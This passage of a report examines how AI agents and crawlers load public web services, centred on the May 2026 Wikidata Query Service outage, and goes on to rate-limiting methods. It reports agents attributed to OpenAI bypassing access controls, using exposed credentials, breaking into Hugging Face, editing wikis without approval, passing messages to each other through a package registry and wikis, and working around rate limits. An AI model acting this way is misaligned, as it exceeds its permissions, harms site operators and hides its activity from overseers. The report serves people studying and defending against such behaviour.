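But the timing fits the query traffic better. In the same discussion, an editor reported that maxlag had dropped from 51 minutes to about 5 seconds at 10:00 UTC, started growing again shortly after 11:00 and passed 8 minutes by 17:30. These times closely match the removal and return of the Virginia servers on 8 May, so the editor was very likely describing that Friday. QuickStatements made few edits that day, and the editor concluded that the tool was probably unrelated.

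(The 51 minutes is not the age of the data. Wikimedia starts to slow bots when the query service's lag stays above ten minutes, while a bot stops at a maxlag of 5 seconds, so the two figures must be on different scales.)

The Friday pause is the closest thing to an experiment in this incident. Lag fell when the engineers kept outside queries away from the Virginia servers and rose when they let the queries back in. The test is imperfect because maxlag may count only the servers in public use, in which case part of the drop came from leaving the slowest servers out of the measurement.

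The engineers planned to exempt the updater from the throttle. One of them had a simple patch ready on Friday but didn't want to deploy it just before a weekend without thinking through its side effects. The exemption might not have prevented the lag entirely, because an exempt updater still has to compete with queries for processor time. When Wikimedia explained a similar overload in April, it said that heavy reading often leaves the servers unable to keep up with writes, without mentioning the throttle.

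### Why the scraper was hard to find

The engineers based Friday's limits on a sample of one in every 128 web requests to all Wikimedia projects. Such a sample works well for finding a client that sends an enormous number of requests, but much less well for finding one that sends fewer, heavier queries.

Suppose a scraper sends one query a second, and each query takes 30 seconds. By Little's law, it keeps an average of 30 workers busy. In an hour it sends 3,600 queries, and about 28 of them are in the sample. Another client sends 100 queries a second that take 0.05 seconds each. It keeps an average of five workers busy but appears in the sample about 2,800 times. An engineer who ranked clients by their number of entries would limit the second client, even though the scraper keeps six times as many workers busy.

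The 28 entries would also be mixed in with a sample of Wikipedia's page views. If the scraper used a different network address for each query, the entries might seem to come from 28 unrelated visitors.

The engineers wrote that the sample had not captured the scraper, but a busy scraper would probably have left some entries. If the sample is a random 1 in 128 requests, the chance that it misses all *N* of the scraper's requests is (127/128)ᴺ, or about 0.04% for 1,000 requests. The scraper more likely left too few entries to stand out, though the engineers' notes don't give its request rate.

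The query service's own logs were a better source because they covered only this service and recorded every query. The engineers searched both the archived logs and the live ones on the servers. Afterwards they decided to add instructions for searching these logs to their runbooks, the guides staff follow during an incident, and to look for better ways to analyse the service's traffic in real time.

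Wikimedia's engineers had encountered a similar problem six months earlier. During the overload of 10 November 2025, they also turned to the query logs when the usual tools showed no obvious abuse. They closed that investigation with plans to repair a log dashboard and ban some abusive queries in advance, but in May they still started with the sample. It is hard to know how much time the full logs would have saved, but the engineers found the scraper on the day they searched them.

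### What the limits did to legitimate users

Novaknown reports that the rate limits in May also affected legitimate users and that Wikimedia later lifted them. More detail is available about January 2026, when scrapers overloaded the same service twice. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Find a solution for SPARQL federation that is blocked by stricter user* includes the engineers' messages from that time.

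The first attack began at about 10:00 UTC, and at its height most queries returned errors. Around noon the engineers blocked bot traffic, and the service recovered. But the number of queries then fell more than they expected, which suggested that they were blocking legitimate bots too. They relaxed the rules at about 14:10, but applied the stricter ones again when the scrapers came back.

One of the programs they blocked sent two requests an hour. Its owner had given it a clear name and a link to its code, as good practice recommends. The service still refused its requests for four hours and returned a message about respecting Wikimedia's robot policy. An engineer replied that this was the wrong message, and that he had applied the block hastily because the service was "completely down". He loosened the rules, found that they were still too strict and loosened them again.

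The engineers whose block caught programs like this one had to choose between refusing some legitimate users and having a service that worked for almost nobody, and they had little time to tell the clients apart.

Some users had trouble even without an attack. Wikimedia requires programs to identify themselves in the User-Agent field, and in February 2026 it ended a temporary exemption for the query service. Some researchers reach the service through another database, which sends part of their query on to Wikidata. If that database doesn't identify itself, Wikimedia blocks the query, whatever User-Agent the researcher's own script uses. One researcher tried several User-Agents without success, and the queries worked again only after the database software was upgraded.

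### Whether OpenAI's agents took part

In May the engineers blamed "aggressive scrapers" and did not name OpenAI. A possible connection to OpenAI became public on 5 October 2026, when Selena Deckelmann, the Wikimedia Foundation's chief product and technology officer, published the results of an investigation. The foundation had looked for agents on its sites after reports about OpenAI's agents elsewhere, using its own records and research by outside groups METR, Transluce and Ruby Hack.

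Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) quotes the statement at length. The foundation believes that OpenAI operated the agents. The agents made millions of automated requests to Wikimedia's public programming interfaces and crawled millions of pages, mostly on Wikidata and on Wikimedia Commons, its media library. They also sent "hundreds of thousands of data queries" to the query service. The foundation said this traffic "may have contributed to a partial outage" in May.

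That wording leaves it uncertain whether OpenAI operated the agents and whether their traffic helped cause the outage. Some news reports were less careful. *Wikimedia Says Rogue AI Agents Abused its Platforms* (Muncaster, 2026) keeps the "may have" about the outage but presents OpenAI's role as a fact. *OpenAI's agents possibly tied to data service disruption in May* (2026), a Reuters story in Business Standard, goes further, saying that the disruption seemed "to have been triggered" as the agents visited pages and sent queries.

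The load from the agents' queries depends heavily on when they were sent. If 300,000 queries all arrived during the outage, that would be about 0.9 a second, and at ten seconds each they would have kept about nine workers busy the whole time. Spread over six months, the same queries would arrive about once a minute and occupy a fifth of one worker. The concentrated queries could easily be part of an overload, while the spread-out ones would hardly be noticeable unless they came in bursts.

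Wikimedia has not said whether OpenAI's agents were the scraper that the sample missed. The engineers blocked that scraper by its "signatures", the features that distinguished its requests, so comparing those with the agents' requests might answer the question. Wikimedia has published a list of the edits it attributes to the agents. If it also listed their queries, with when each one arrived and how long it ran, outsiders could check how much of the load came from the agents.

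OpenAI told Reuters that it appreciated Wikimedia's "detailed findings" and was working with the foundation to analyse the activity. In that statement, OpenAI neither accepted nor disputed that it had a part in the outage. By late September, it had notified more than 100 organisations of "misaligned agent activity", but Wikimedia has not said whether OpenAI ever notified it.

The agents also edited Wikimedia's wikis, so their conduct as a whole was not read-only. They did not seek the approval that bots need, though almost all of these edits were tests in sandbox areas. A few edits changed the settings of a citation tool, and the foundation believes the agents wanted it to fetch data from other websites for them. Agents also tried and failed to use Etherpad, a note-taking tool that Wikimedia hosts, for the same purpose (Greig, 2026, *Wikimedia Foundation*). The foundation found no evidence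 that anyone had compromised its systems or data.

A ban on writing would have prevented the edits, but it would not have stopped any of the queries to the query service. The case is therefore relevant to read-only access even though the agents also made edits. It would be stronger evidence about agents if Wikimedia knew how they produced the queries. A model may have chosen each query after reading the previous result, or an agent may have written a script that sent them all.

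### Whether the database was the main weakness

The main problem was arguably the query service itself, since many websites receive millions of automated requests without a four-day outage. The service ran on Blazegraph, a database that its developers abandoned in 2018 and that was not built for a collection of Wikidata's size. Novaknown cites a Wikimedia engineer who wrote in April 2025 that the database had become increasingly unstable as it grew, and that one earlier corruption had taken about 60 days to repair. In a May 2026 redesign document, Wikimedia described the service as operationally fragile and hard to observe.

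Wikimedia had already tried to reduce the problem by moving information about scholarly publications, which made up more than half of Wikidata's statements, into a separate database. A contributor to The Signpost writes that difficulties with Wikidata had slowed its growth for some years, and that Wikimedia plans to move to a new query engine by summer 2027.

The service had been overloaded at least four times in the six months before the outage. On 10 November 2025, lag rose in the Texas data centre for about 20 minutes in the morning and in both data centres for more than two hours in the afternoon. The two scraper attacks came in January. Heavy load began again on 2 April and lasted about five days, and Wikimedia said several clients were straining the service at once.

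Some of the lag that spring may have had another cause. Bots began to have trouble on 25 March, almost exactly when Wikimedia switched its main data centre from Texas to Virginia. An editor asked whether the switch was responsible, but the discussion doesn't settle the question.

The November overload may have been an ordinary day that an old database couldn't handle, or it may have involved a scraper that nobody identified. The engineers saw no blatant abuse and never established the cause. A healthy service shouldn't slow down for hours under ordinary traffic, so the overload can seem to be the best evidence for a weak database. The May outage weakens that argument because the usual tools failed to show an important scraper, which was visible only in the service's logs. The search of the logs in November was inconclusive.

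The evidence that traffic triggered the May outage is fairly strong. The engineers blocked a scraper between 10 and 12 May, but they were still running the same old database. The database's age helps explain why that much traffic overloaded it. The throttle that blocked the updater was a separate mistake, and the same rule could cause the same problem on a newer database.

A stronger database would probably have prevented this outage or made it much milder. Whoever sent the queries is still partly responsible, because timeouts and 429 replies are signs that a client should slow down, even if its operator knows nothing about Blazegraph. A charity's public service is also more likely than a large company's to depend on old software that it can't quickly replace.

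## Other documented cases and what the traffic figures show

The May outage cut users off from the Wikidata Query Service, but nobody has established that AI agents helped cause it. In most other published cases, either the harm is well documented but a crawler sent the requests, or an agent probably sent the requests but nobody has reported any harm. The clearest exception happened inside OpenAI.

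### An outage that agents caused

OpenAI runs a package registry, a server from which other programs download software, for its own research. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that "sustained high-volume agent activity" had made the registry unavailable by 4 July 2026 and that the company had rebuilt it by 8 July. OpenAI ran both the agents and the server, so there is no doubt about who sent the traffic.

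This isn't a read-only case, though, because the agents also wrote to the registry and got around its access controls. OpenAI doesn't say how many requests they sent or how much of the load came from reading and how much from writing. Agents with only read access could presumably have sent as many download requests, but the case doesn't show that those alone would have taken the registry down. The outage was also internal, and OpenAI says its products remained available.

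The engineers fixed the security holes they knew about, rebuilt the registry and resumed the tests. The people leading the response did not yet realise that agents were using the registry to exchange messages, and the agents soon found a way to do so again. An overload can therefore be an early sign that agents are doing something their operator doesn't understand, and repairing the server may not stop them.

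### OpenAI's notices to other organisations

Later that month, agents from OpenAI's cybersecurity tests broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then began reviewing what its agents had done online during training and testing. By 26 September it had notified more than 100 organisations, according to Zahn's *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents*. OpenAI notifies an organisation if a model has bypassed the organisation's security controls without authorisation or affected the availability of its systems.

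It is unclear from the total how many of the notices concerned availability. OpenAI has published five groups of cases: bypassed access controls, use of exposed credentials, injected queries or commands, access to the internal workings of running software, and "agent spam", which means posting on other people's sites. None of the groups is about overload, but OpenAI sorted the cases by what the agents did rather than by the effect on the site. If an agent got around a site's controls and then slowed the site down, OpenAI might well have put the case under bypassed access controls.

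The review may also be poorly suited to finding overloads. OpenAI is searching about 50 petabytes of its own records, at a cost of more than half a million dollars a day. AI models narrow down the results in three passes, and then people look at each case. A reviewer can recognise an agent that bypassed a control because its log shows something unusual, but an agent that helps overload a server may do nothing unusual. If a thousand agents each read thirty pages of the same site within a few minutes, the site receives 30,000 requests, but each agent's log looks like ordinary research. To find such a case, someone would have to add up the requests to each site across all the logs.

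The cases OpenAI has already examined probably include few severe outages. *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) lists impaired availability among the problems the company began its notices with. A site's owner would also probably have noticed a long outage and complained. One month into the review, OpenAI had found no other compromise as serious as the one at Hugging Face, but it expected more cases as it worked back through earlier months.

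The total is also a poor measure of harm, because OpenAI sends a notice when in doubt and says that a notice doesn't imply that anyone's system was compromised. The agents came from its research environment, not ChatGPT, so the total doesn't show how often customers' agents cause trouble.

### Many requests, no reported harm

Some of the affected sites belong to governments and universities. OpenAI says this is partly because research agents look for authoritative public sources. One such source is UNCTADstat, where the UN's trade and development agency makes its statistics public. SiliconANGLE's *Researcher links 16,000 scans of a UN statistics portal to OpenAI agents* (2026) reports that Rowan Howard-Jones, an independent engineer, found more than 16,000 scans of the portal between 13 April and 19 June 2026. Howard-Jones considers it highly likely that OpenAI ran the agents behind them.

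Sixteen thousand scans over 68 days is about 235 a day, or one every six minutes. The looping agent in the earlier example sends a request every five seconds, so it exceeds that 68-day total in a single day. The portal's other users probably noticed nothing unless the scans came in bursts or triggered very heavy queries.

The agents' response to refusals is more worrying than the number of requests. The portal rate-limited 82 of the requests, and the agents kept going and found other ways to get the data. Howard-Jones compared them to "someone, or something, that won't take 'no' for an answer". At one request every six minutes, their persistence does little damage to availability, but the same behavior from thousands of agents could considerably prolong an overload on a server already near capacity.

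OpenAI told The Wall Street Journal that it was reviewing the findings and had offered the UN a briefing. Its spokeswoman said most of the activity examined so far was routine research, such as reading public web pages. That eases security concerns, but routine reading could still put a heavy load on the UN's systems.

Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, reports that agents requested a news page at Vanderbilt University tens of thousands of times, according to the university's public statistics page. The researcher Kenneth DeGraff linked some of this activity to the agents that researchers had found on other sites and attributed to OpenAI. Nolan doesn't mention an outage or give the period over which the requests arrived. If 50,000 requests arrived in one day, they would average about one every two seconds, which most university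 websites can handle easily, especially if the page is cached.

The Vanderbilt requests also left the agents' queries about FBI crime data, along with one person's access key, in a log that anyone could read. A ban on writing to the university's website would not have prevented this.

### What crawlers cost the sites they read

The evidence about crawlers is much better, mostly because they have visited the same sites for years and often identify themselves. The best-known figures are Wikimedia's from April 2025, in which bots made 35% of page views but 65% of the most resource-intensive requests. If bot traffic doubled and everything else stayed the same, page views would rise by 35% and the most resource-intensive requests by 65%, so a site that planned its capacity by page views would buy too little.

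Wikimedia Deutschland, Wikimedia's German chapter, described the problem again in March 2026. *The Challenge of Generative AI* distinguishes short spikes in traffic, such as those during major news events, from the constant requests that bots send. Wikipedia handles the spikes easily, but the constant load takes resources from volunteers and readers and can make the site less stable for them. The Wikimedia Foundation sells large commercial users a separate interface to the same data, so companies that choose to use it pay some of the cost they cause.

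Extra traffic can burden a site without taking it down. Tumbleson (2026), an engineer who runs a small website about the video game Halo Infinite, counted 29.3 million requests between 17 and 31 May 2026, or about 23 a second. According to the log, 52% came from bots, including 4.6 million from GPTBot, an OpenAI crawler. Four years earlier, Tumbleson had complained about roughly 50,000 requests a day on the same site. By May 2026 it was receiving about two million a day, which was straining his equipment.

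University libraries have similar complaints. Annie Johnson of the University of Delaware Library thinks AI companies are drawn to UDSpace, the university's online repository, because it holds a lot of high-quality data. Librarians at Duke University and the University of North Carolina have also noticed bots. High-quality data makes a repository attractive to crawlers as well as useful to scholars, and it probably attracts research agents too.

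According to The Scholarly Kitchen (2026), a blog about academic publishing, these repositories can either pay for extra servers that mostly sit idle, or block ranges of addresses and rent capacity during a spike, which disrupts their service. Suppose a repository receives 10 requests a second for 23 hours a day and 100 a second for the remaining hour. If it buys enough capacity to stay online during the busiest hour, it uses about 14% of that capacity on average.

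Crawlers also distort the statistics that repositories use to justify their funding. Many publishers have privately told The Scholarly Kitchen's contributors that they fear their usage figures are "effectively junk". Even if a library's servers can easily handle the traffic, it could lose money if its funders stop believing that anyone reads what it hosts.

Sites that host open-source software have also had trouble with crawlers, which Techdirt's 2025 article on Wikimedia described as bringing them "to their knees". Such accounts are less precise than Wikimedia's figures and are often written by people who are annoyed. But they come from several kinds of institution with different software, so an old database like Wikidata's can't fully explain the problem.

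How far these precedents apply to an agent depends on how closely its reading resembles a crawler's. The historian's agent, which reads 600 obscure pages, is much more like a crawler than an agent that answers a question from two popular pages.

### Who counts the traffic

"AI agent traffic" on the network of DataDome, which sells protection against unwanted bots, rose 41.5% in the third quarter of 2026, to nearly 25 billion requests, according to *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (Pogorelec, 2026). But 12.4 billion of those requests, or 49.7%, came from two Meta bots, one of which gathers pages for AI answers, and not from programs like the historian's agent.

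Other companies publish counts of their own. Akamai reports on the sites whose pages it delivers. PPC Land describes a study by Botify, which analysed the server logs of large companies. TollBit's *State of the Bots* sorts the bots that visit publishers by their purpose. The companies sell different things and use different categories:

| Company | What it sells | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| DataDome | Bot protection | "AI agents", including crawlers, fetchers and browsers that agents operate |
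| Akamai | Page delivery and security | "AI bots", including crawlers and fetchers |
| Botify | Software that helps websites appear in search results | Requests from three named OpenAI bots |
| TollBit | Tools for charging AI companies for access | Bots that collect training data, build search indexes or retrieve pages for a user's question |

(TollBit calls all three of its types "agents" as well, although its description of them fits crawlers and fetchers.)

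DataDome's separate category of "agentic browsers", meaning browsers operated by an AI agent, is closer to what this report means by agents. These browsers made 58.2 million requests in September, roughly 0.7% of the 8.3 billion that all of DataDome's "AI agents" made in an average month that quarter. Requests from all "AI agents" rose by about 7.3 billion from the second quarter to the third, some 125 times the number agentic browsers made in September. Crawlers and fetchers therefore account for nearly all of the growth, although agents may have triggered some of the fetches.

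Traffic from agentic browsers is small but growing much faster. It nearly quintupled in a month, from 12.5 million requests in August. A third of September's total came from Muse, Meta's personal agent, which became fully available on 22 September, but traffic more than tripled even without it. One month that includes a major launch is a weak basis for a forecast, and traffic from another agentic browser, Comet, fell by 65% between July and September.

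A request from an agentic browser may also take more work than a crawler's. In a sample of Muse's traffic, 8.9% of requests went to pages such as logins, payments, shopping carts and forms, which a cache usually can't answer. If each request from an agentic browser took ten times as much work as the average for other AI traffic, these browsers would have caused about 7% of the work in September instead of 0.7%. Nobody has published the real ratio. Some agentic browser visits also end in a purchase or a submitted form, so they aren't purely reads.

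The overall growth of 41.5% may be a slowdown from the previous quarter. DataDome recorded nearly half of its AI traffic from January to September in the third quarter. If "nearly half" means 48%, the first quarter had about 9 billion requests and the second about 18 billion, so traffic almost doubled between them. If it means 45%, there was no slowdown. DataDome's total can also rise because the company gains customers, even if no single website gets more traffic.

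Akamai and DataDome disagree about which company sends the most AI bot traffic. In November 2025, Akamai attributed 42.4% of AI bot requests to OpenAI, more than twice the share of the next company. Less than a year later, Meta's bots led by a wide margin on DataDome's network, and GPTBot was no longer among the top four. Both counts could be correct, since the two companies protect different websites and Meta may have expanded its crawling in the meantime, but neither is a reliable guide to the web as a whole.

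Averages across large networks can also hide what happens to one site. Botify's data from November 2024 to March 2026 includes more than 250 billion log records, of which about 7 billion, or under 3%, came from OpenAI's bots. But GPTBot alone made almost 16% of the requests to Tumbleson's Halo site. Large retailers and travel companies have many human customers, so even heavy crawling makes up a small share of their traffic. A small site has fewer human visitors and usually a smaller server.

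Botify's approach usefully separates crawling from fetching. OpenAI uses one of its three bot names, ChatGPT-User, when a person asks ChatGPT to open a page. The two kinds of traffic can move in opposite directions, which a single total for OpenAI's bots would hide. According to PPC Land's headline, OpenAI's crawling tripled after the release of GPT-5, while the number of ChatGPT users may have been falling.

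All of these companies have an interest in how customers see bots. DataDome's head of threat research used the Muse figures to argue that organisations need to check the identity and intent of agents, which is the sort of service DataDome offers. TollBit wants governments to require automated agents to identify themselves, and it's much easier to charge a bot that does. These interests are a reason to be careful with the companies' labels, since a rise in "agent traffic" attracts more attention than a rise in crawling. But the companies have better data than almost anyone else, and their interests are no reason to think the counts are wrong.

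### Why it is hard to tell who sent the requests

A network address often identifies only the company that rents out the computer. In DataDome's sample, 99.3% of Muse's requests came from cloud and content-delivery networks, which many other programs also use. A site's owner may be unable to tell from the address whether such a request came from a personal agent, a price-comparison tool or a student's script.

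Howard-Jones combined several clues to link the UN scans to OpenAI. Pages the agents built carried labels such as "CHATGPTTEST1", which anyone could have typed. Howard-Jones also traced related activity on a small public wiki to 54 addresses in Microsoft's cloud. Of these, 45 had also been used to edit a dormant German wiki where researchers had found agents trading messages. An overlap that large is unlikely to be a coincidence, so the addresses are better evidence than the labels. But they link the UN scans to OpenAI only if the agents on the German wiki were OpenAI's, so "highly likely" is a fair description of the link.

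Other senders don't label their requests. The GDELT Project, which runs an open database of world news, describes a visitor that made just over 6,000 requests in 13 hours from 14 addresses. Listed in time order, the requests looked like one person clicking on a few items. When GDELT's staff grouped them by page, they saw that the visitor was searching systematically, reading each result and adjusting its next query. An agent behaves this way, but a person with a well-written script could produce the same pattern. At about eight requests a minute, the traffic was far too light to cause trouble, and a site whose staff hadn't examined it this closely would have counted it as human.

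Some labels are false. A scraper can identify itself as GPTBot to try to gain access to a site, and its requests are then counted as OpenAI's. A bot can also use the name of an ordinary browser. Tumbleson's log shows about 940,000 "human" requests a day, nearly 19 times the daily total he had complained about four years earlier. The site may have become more popular, but if a tenth of those requests came from unrecognised bots, the bots' share would be 57% instead of 52%.

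The published cases also depend on where people looked. In September 2026, within hours of the first report about the German wiki, volunteers began finding more sites that the agents had used, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). They could do this because wikis keep public edit histories and some sites, like Vanderbilt's, publish their statistics. When a company's own agents slow down its internal database, there is no similar public record. The volunteers were also following traces of agents they already suspected were OpenAI's, so the published cases provide little evidence about how other companies' agents behave.

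Sampling causes errors too. At Wikimedia, an important scraper did not show up in a sample of web requests. A small site may have neither a sample nor a long-term record. Tumbleson could report on only two weeks because his server deleted older statistics to make room for new ones.

Traffic totals that include crawlers probably overstate the role of agents, and people now readily blame "AI bots" when a server is busy. Lists of incidents more likely understate that role, because an engineer who restarts an overloaded database often has no reason to find out what sent the queries. These errors don't cancel out, because one affects estimates of traffic volume and the other affects counts of incidents.

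The missing information is split between OpenAI, which has records of what its agents requested, and the organisations it notified, which have, or once had, records of how their servers responded. If OpenAI sent each organisation a list of the times and addresses of its agents' requests, the organisation could check whether its site had slowed down then. OpenAI would need to do this fairly soon, because many servers delete their logs after a few weeks.

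## Limits set by the system being read

A site's owner often can't tell which requests come from agents, but can still limit how much capacity each client uses.

### The token bucket

Many rate limiters use a method called the token bucket. The server keeps a store of permits for each client, called "tokens", which are unrelated to the tokens a language model reads and writes. The store refills at a steady *r* permits a second, up to a maximum of *b*, and each request uses one. While the store is empty, the server refuses the client's requests, usually with a 429 ("Too Many Requests") reply.

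A client with a full store starts with *b* permits, and at most *rt* more arrive over the next *t* seconds. In any period of *t* seconds, the number of requests that get through is therefore at most

*b* + *rt*

With a refill of 5 permits a second and a store of 20, one client can send at most 20 + 5 × 10 = 70 requests in ten seconds. It can send the first 20 at once, which suits a browser loading a page with many images. After that it can send 5 a second, so the historian's agent would need a little over two hours for its 40,000 lookups.

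Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American politics, allows 5 requests a second for its bulk data, with a store of 10, and adds a quota (a cap on total use over a longer period) of 50 requests a day (*Rate limiting*). A client that starts with a full store and sends requests as fast as the rate limit allows will use up the day's quota in eight seconds.

The token bucket limits each client's requests but not the total. If 1,000 clients have separate buckets with the first settings, 70,000 requests can get through in ten seconds. The server in the queueing example can finish only 1,000 in that time. Its owner could prevent the overload by adding a bucket shared by all clients, but then the clients that send the most requests would get most of the permits.

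The definition of a "client" therefore matters as much as *r* and *b*. If each network address has its own bucket, a scraper with 1,000 addresses gets 1,000 buckets. If each company has one bucket, all the customers of a popular agent share it, and one customer's runaway loop can use up everyone's permits.

Wikimedia has listed its requirements for a rate limiter for its APIs. All its sites share one counter, so a client can't get around the limit by spreading requests over many wikis. Cached replies don't count, because they use few resources. Wikimedia also wants separate counters for seconds and minutes, and would rather count over the last 60 seconds than over each clock minute. With a limit of 60 per clock minute, a client could send 60 requests just before noon and 60 just after, making 120 within two seconds.

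### Requests, workers and estimated cost

A token bucket counts requests, so it does little against slow queries. Suppose a client with the 20-permit bucket sends queries that each take ten seconds to the 40-worker server described earlier. After four seconds, the bucket has admitted 20 + 5 × 4 = 40 queries and every worker is busy, although the client never exceeded its limit.

A cap on simultaneous requests can keep one client from occupying every worker. If each client can have only four requests in progress, it can't occupy more than four workers, however slow its queries are. By Little's law, four workers can handle 80 requests a second if each takes 0.05 seconds, but only one every 2.5 seconds if each takes ten seconds. The cap therefore limits slow queries without the owner having to identify them in advance. But ten clients with four slow queries each can still occupy all the workers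 in a 40-worker system, and the cap doesn't limit how much memory each query uses.

A system can limit each user based on the work their queries are likely to cause. GitHub's *Rate limits and query limits for the GraphQL API* describes such a limit for an interface where one request can ask for several layers of data. Each user normally has 5,000 points an hour. In GitHub's example, a query asks for 100 software projects, 50 reported issues in each project and 60 labels on each issue. GitHub has to fetch the list of projects once, a list of issues 100 times and a list of labels up to 5,000 times. It counts this as 5,101 internal requests, divides by 100 and rounds the result, so the query uses 51 points.

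A user can send 98 of these queries an hour, or 5,000 small ones that each use the minimum of one point. A plain limit of 5,000 queries an hour would allow about 25 million internal requests instead of half a million.

GitHub can estimate how much work a query will take because every query must specify how many items to return from each list, up to 100. The estimate is a maximum, so the same query gets the same estimate for a project with two issues as for one with fifty. SQL and SPARQL queries usually contain no such numbers, so the system's owner may find out how much work they take only by running them.

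The Wikidata Query Service therefore measures the work after a query has run. In *How to handle too many requests on Wikidata using SPARQLWrapper*, theQman asked why about a thousand consecutive lookups had led to a 429 reply. According to the service's manual, quoted in the answer, each client is allowed 60 seconds of processing time and 30 failed queries every minute. A client is a combination of User-Agent and network address, so a scraper that changes either one gets a new allowance.

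GitHub limits each user to 100 requests in progress at once, and GraphQL queries to 60 seconds of processor time a minute. It also limits points per minute, counting a GraphQL read as one point and a write as five.

When a user runs out of hourly points, GitHub replies with status code 200, which normally means success, and puts the error in the content. An agent's tool that waits only after a 429 would pass this reply to the model as an ordinary result.

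### Timeouts, quotas, result caps and read copies

Each kind of limit protects a different resource, so owners usually need more than one:

| Limit | What it mainly protects | What can still cause an overload |
|---|---|---|
| Token bucket | Connections and request handling | A few slow queries |
| Cap on simultaneous requests | Workers | Many clients at once |
| Cost-based limit | Processor time and memory | Queries with a wrong estimate |
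| Statement timeout | Workers, and tables that a long read would lock | Many short queries |
| Result-size cap | Bandwidth, and memory for results | Long searches with short answers |
| Quota | Money and total capacity | Short bursts |
| Separate read copy | The database where people write | Heavy reading of the copy |

A statement timeout stops a query that has run too long. GitHub stops requests after 10 seconds, while the Wikidata Query Service allowed 60 seconds, according to slides by Malyshev (2018). Under a token-bucket limit, a client can have at most *b* + *rT* queries in progress when the timeout is *T* seconds, because every query still running arrived within the last *T* seconds. With the 20-permit bucket, that is 320 queries for a 60-second timeout, 70 for ten seconds and 25 for one second. A server with 40 workers would therefore need a cap on simultaneous requests as well,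 even with the ten-second timeout.

A query that times out after 60 seconds has still used a minute of a worker's time and returned nothing, and the client may send it again. GitHub discourages this by deducting extra points for the next hour after a timeout. The Wikidata Query Service's limit on failed queries has a similar effect.

A timeout protects the database only if it stops the query running there as well as the client's wait for an answer. Remote.It's *Incidet summary of 7/8/2026 outage* (2026) describes an outage that began when a software update overloaded the company's database. The engineers reversed the update at once, but requests that had already started kept loading the database, and they had to turn off GraphQL access while the long queries cleared. No agent was involved, but a database owner who blocks a runaway agent could have the same problem with queries the agent has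 already sent.

A result-size cap limits how much data a query can return. GitHub's cap is 500,000 items per query, whereas Malyshev's slides list none for the Wikidata Query Service. Such a cap does little to limit how much data a query searches, since a count over a whole table returns a single number.

A read copy moves the searching to another machine. A careless agent can then slow down other readers of the copy, but it doesn't use the processor or memory of the main database. Keeping the copy up to date also takes capacity. An owner who can afford several copies could set one aside for bulk readers. For birthplaces, it wouldn't matter much if that copy were a day behind.

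### Load shedding and priorities

Many clients together can overload a server even if each stays within its limit. The server's owner can respond with load shedding, which means refusing some requests so that the server can answer the rest. The owner must then decide whose requests to refuse.

In the earlier retry example, a server that could answer 100 requests a second received 200 and answered 89 because refusals also took some work. Suppose 50 of the 200 come from people and 150 from bulk readers. If the server refuses requests at random, people get answers to about 22 of their 50. If it serves people first, they get all 50 answers and the bulk readers get 39. The server does the same amount of work in both cases.

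The owner can also keep separate pools of workers. A server with 40 workers might reserve 5 for its own maintenance, 20 for people and 15 for bulk readers. Slow bulk queries can then fill only their own pool, but the workers reserved for people sit idle at night while bulk readers wait. Bulk readers could borrow those idle workers, but a worker running a ten-second query isn't free until the query ends, so queries on borrowed workers need a short timeout.

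Maintenance traffic needs its own pool or an exemption because the damage from refusing it builds up. When the Wikidata Query Service's throttle refused the service's own updates in May 2026, the data grew more outdated every hour. An engineer wrote on Wikimedia Phabricator that, in the longer term, throttling belongs in the gateway that receives outside requests. If updates don't pass through the gateway, a limit there can't refuse them. Refusing requests at the gateway also uses none of the database's resources. But the gateway can't measure how hard each query is to answer unless the database reports it.

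Clients can also help by accepting a lower priority. Wikidata asks programs to set the lowest timeout that makes sense for their data and to use maxlag, a setting that makes a program wait when the servers are lagging. An agent's tool could do both without involving the model.

The status code can indicate why a request was refused. Wikimedia sends a 429 when a client has exceeded its own limit, and may send a 503 ("Service Unavailable") when a system such as a database server is overloaded. An operator whose agent receives 429 replies should reduce its request rate, but the agent may not have caused a 503. If the reply gives no waiting time, Wikimedia asks clients to wait at least five seconds or use exponential backoff.

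Priorities work only if the owner can tell people, maintenance programs and bulk readers apart. The owner can easily identify maintenance programs, because the owner runs them, but people and bulk readers are harder to identify.

### Robots.txt and User-Agent labels

The robots.txt file is the oldest way to manage automated visitors. Compliance is voluntary, because the file cannot stop a program from requesting a page. CJR's *Cloudflare Blocks AI Bots from Scraping Web Content Without Permission* says that ignoring it is generally considered bad etiquette but is not illegal. Nakashima (2026), in *AI bots ignored our “do not enter” sign*, reports that AI bots ignored the file at a small Californian news site, which then found a way to block them.

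Zyte's *State of Web Access 2026* (2026) examined 11,100 landing pages. On 12.7% of sites, robots.txt barred AI crawlers by name, and on another 27.2% it barred all bots. Only 1.8% explicitly allowed AI crawlers. Zyte is a scraping company with an interest in how open the web looks, but anyone can check a site's robots.txt file.

Robots.txt is also a crude way to control load. It can allow or forbid a path, but it has no standard way to limit the number of requests. Newer opt-outs have the same limitation. TechRadar's *OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic are joining forces* reports on one that lets sites refuse the use of their pages for AI training. An agent that reads those pages to answer a question could still send just as many requests.

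User-Agent labels at least let a system's owner set a different limit for each program. Wikimedia's *Add support for new global API limits* (2026) announced limits across all of Wikimedia's programming interfaces in March, because automated requests had risen since 2024 and were causing "unsustainable load". By 12 March, Wikimedia (2026) had turned on the first limits, which applied to anonymous bots and to browsers without a login. Programs that identify themselves can get higher limits, which gives operators a reason to label their programs honestly. Tools on Wikimedia's own hosting service were exempt for the time being.

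The new limits soon affected OpenRefine, a program for cleaning up messy data. One of its services matches names to Wikidata entries. OpenRefine's *Wikidata reconciliation service changes / Wikimedia rate limits* describes how this service, which ran on a private server, hit the limits. Its operators redirected users to a copy on Wikimedia's own hosting, where the exemption applied. This helped users but presumably did little to reduce Wikimedia's load, since the same lookups still reached its servers.

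### Signed requests

A cryptographic signature is much harder to fake than a label. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes a protocol called Web Bot Auth. An agent's operator creates a pair of keys, keeps the private one and publishes the public one at a web address. The agent's software signs each request with the private key and includes the address. The site fetches the public key from that address, stores it and uses it to check the signature. If the signature is valid, the request was signed with a key that belongs to that address, and the site can give the address its own rate limit.

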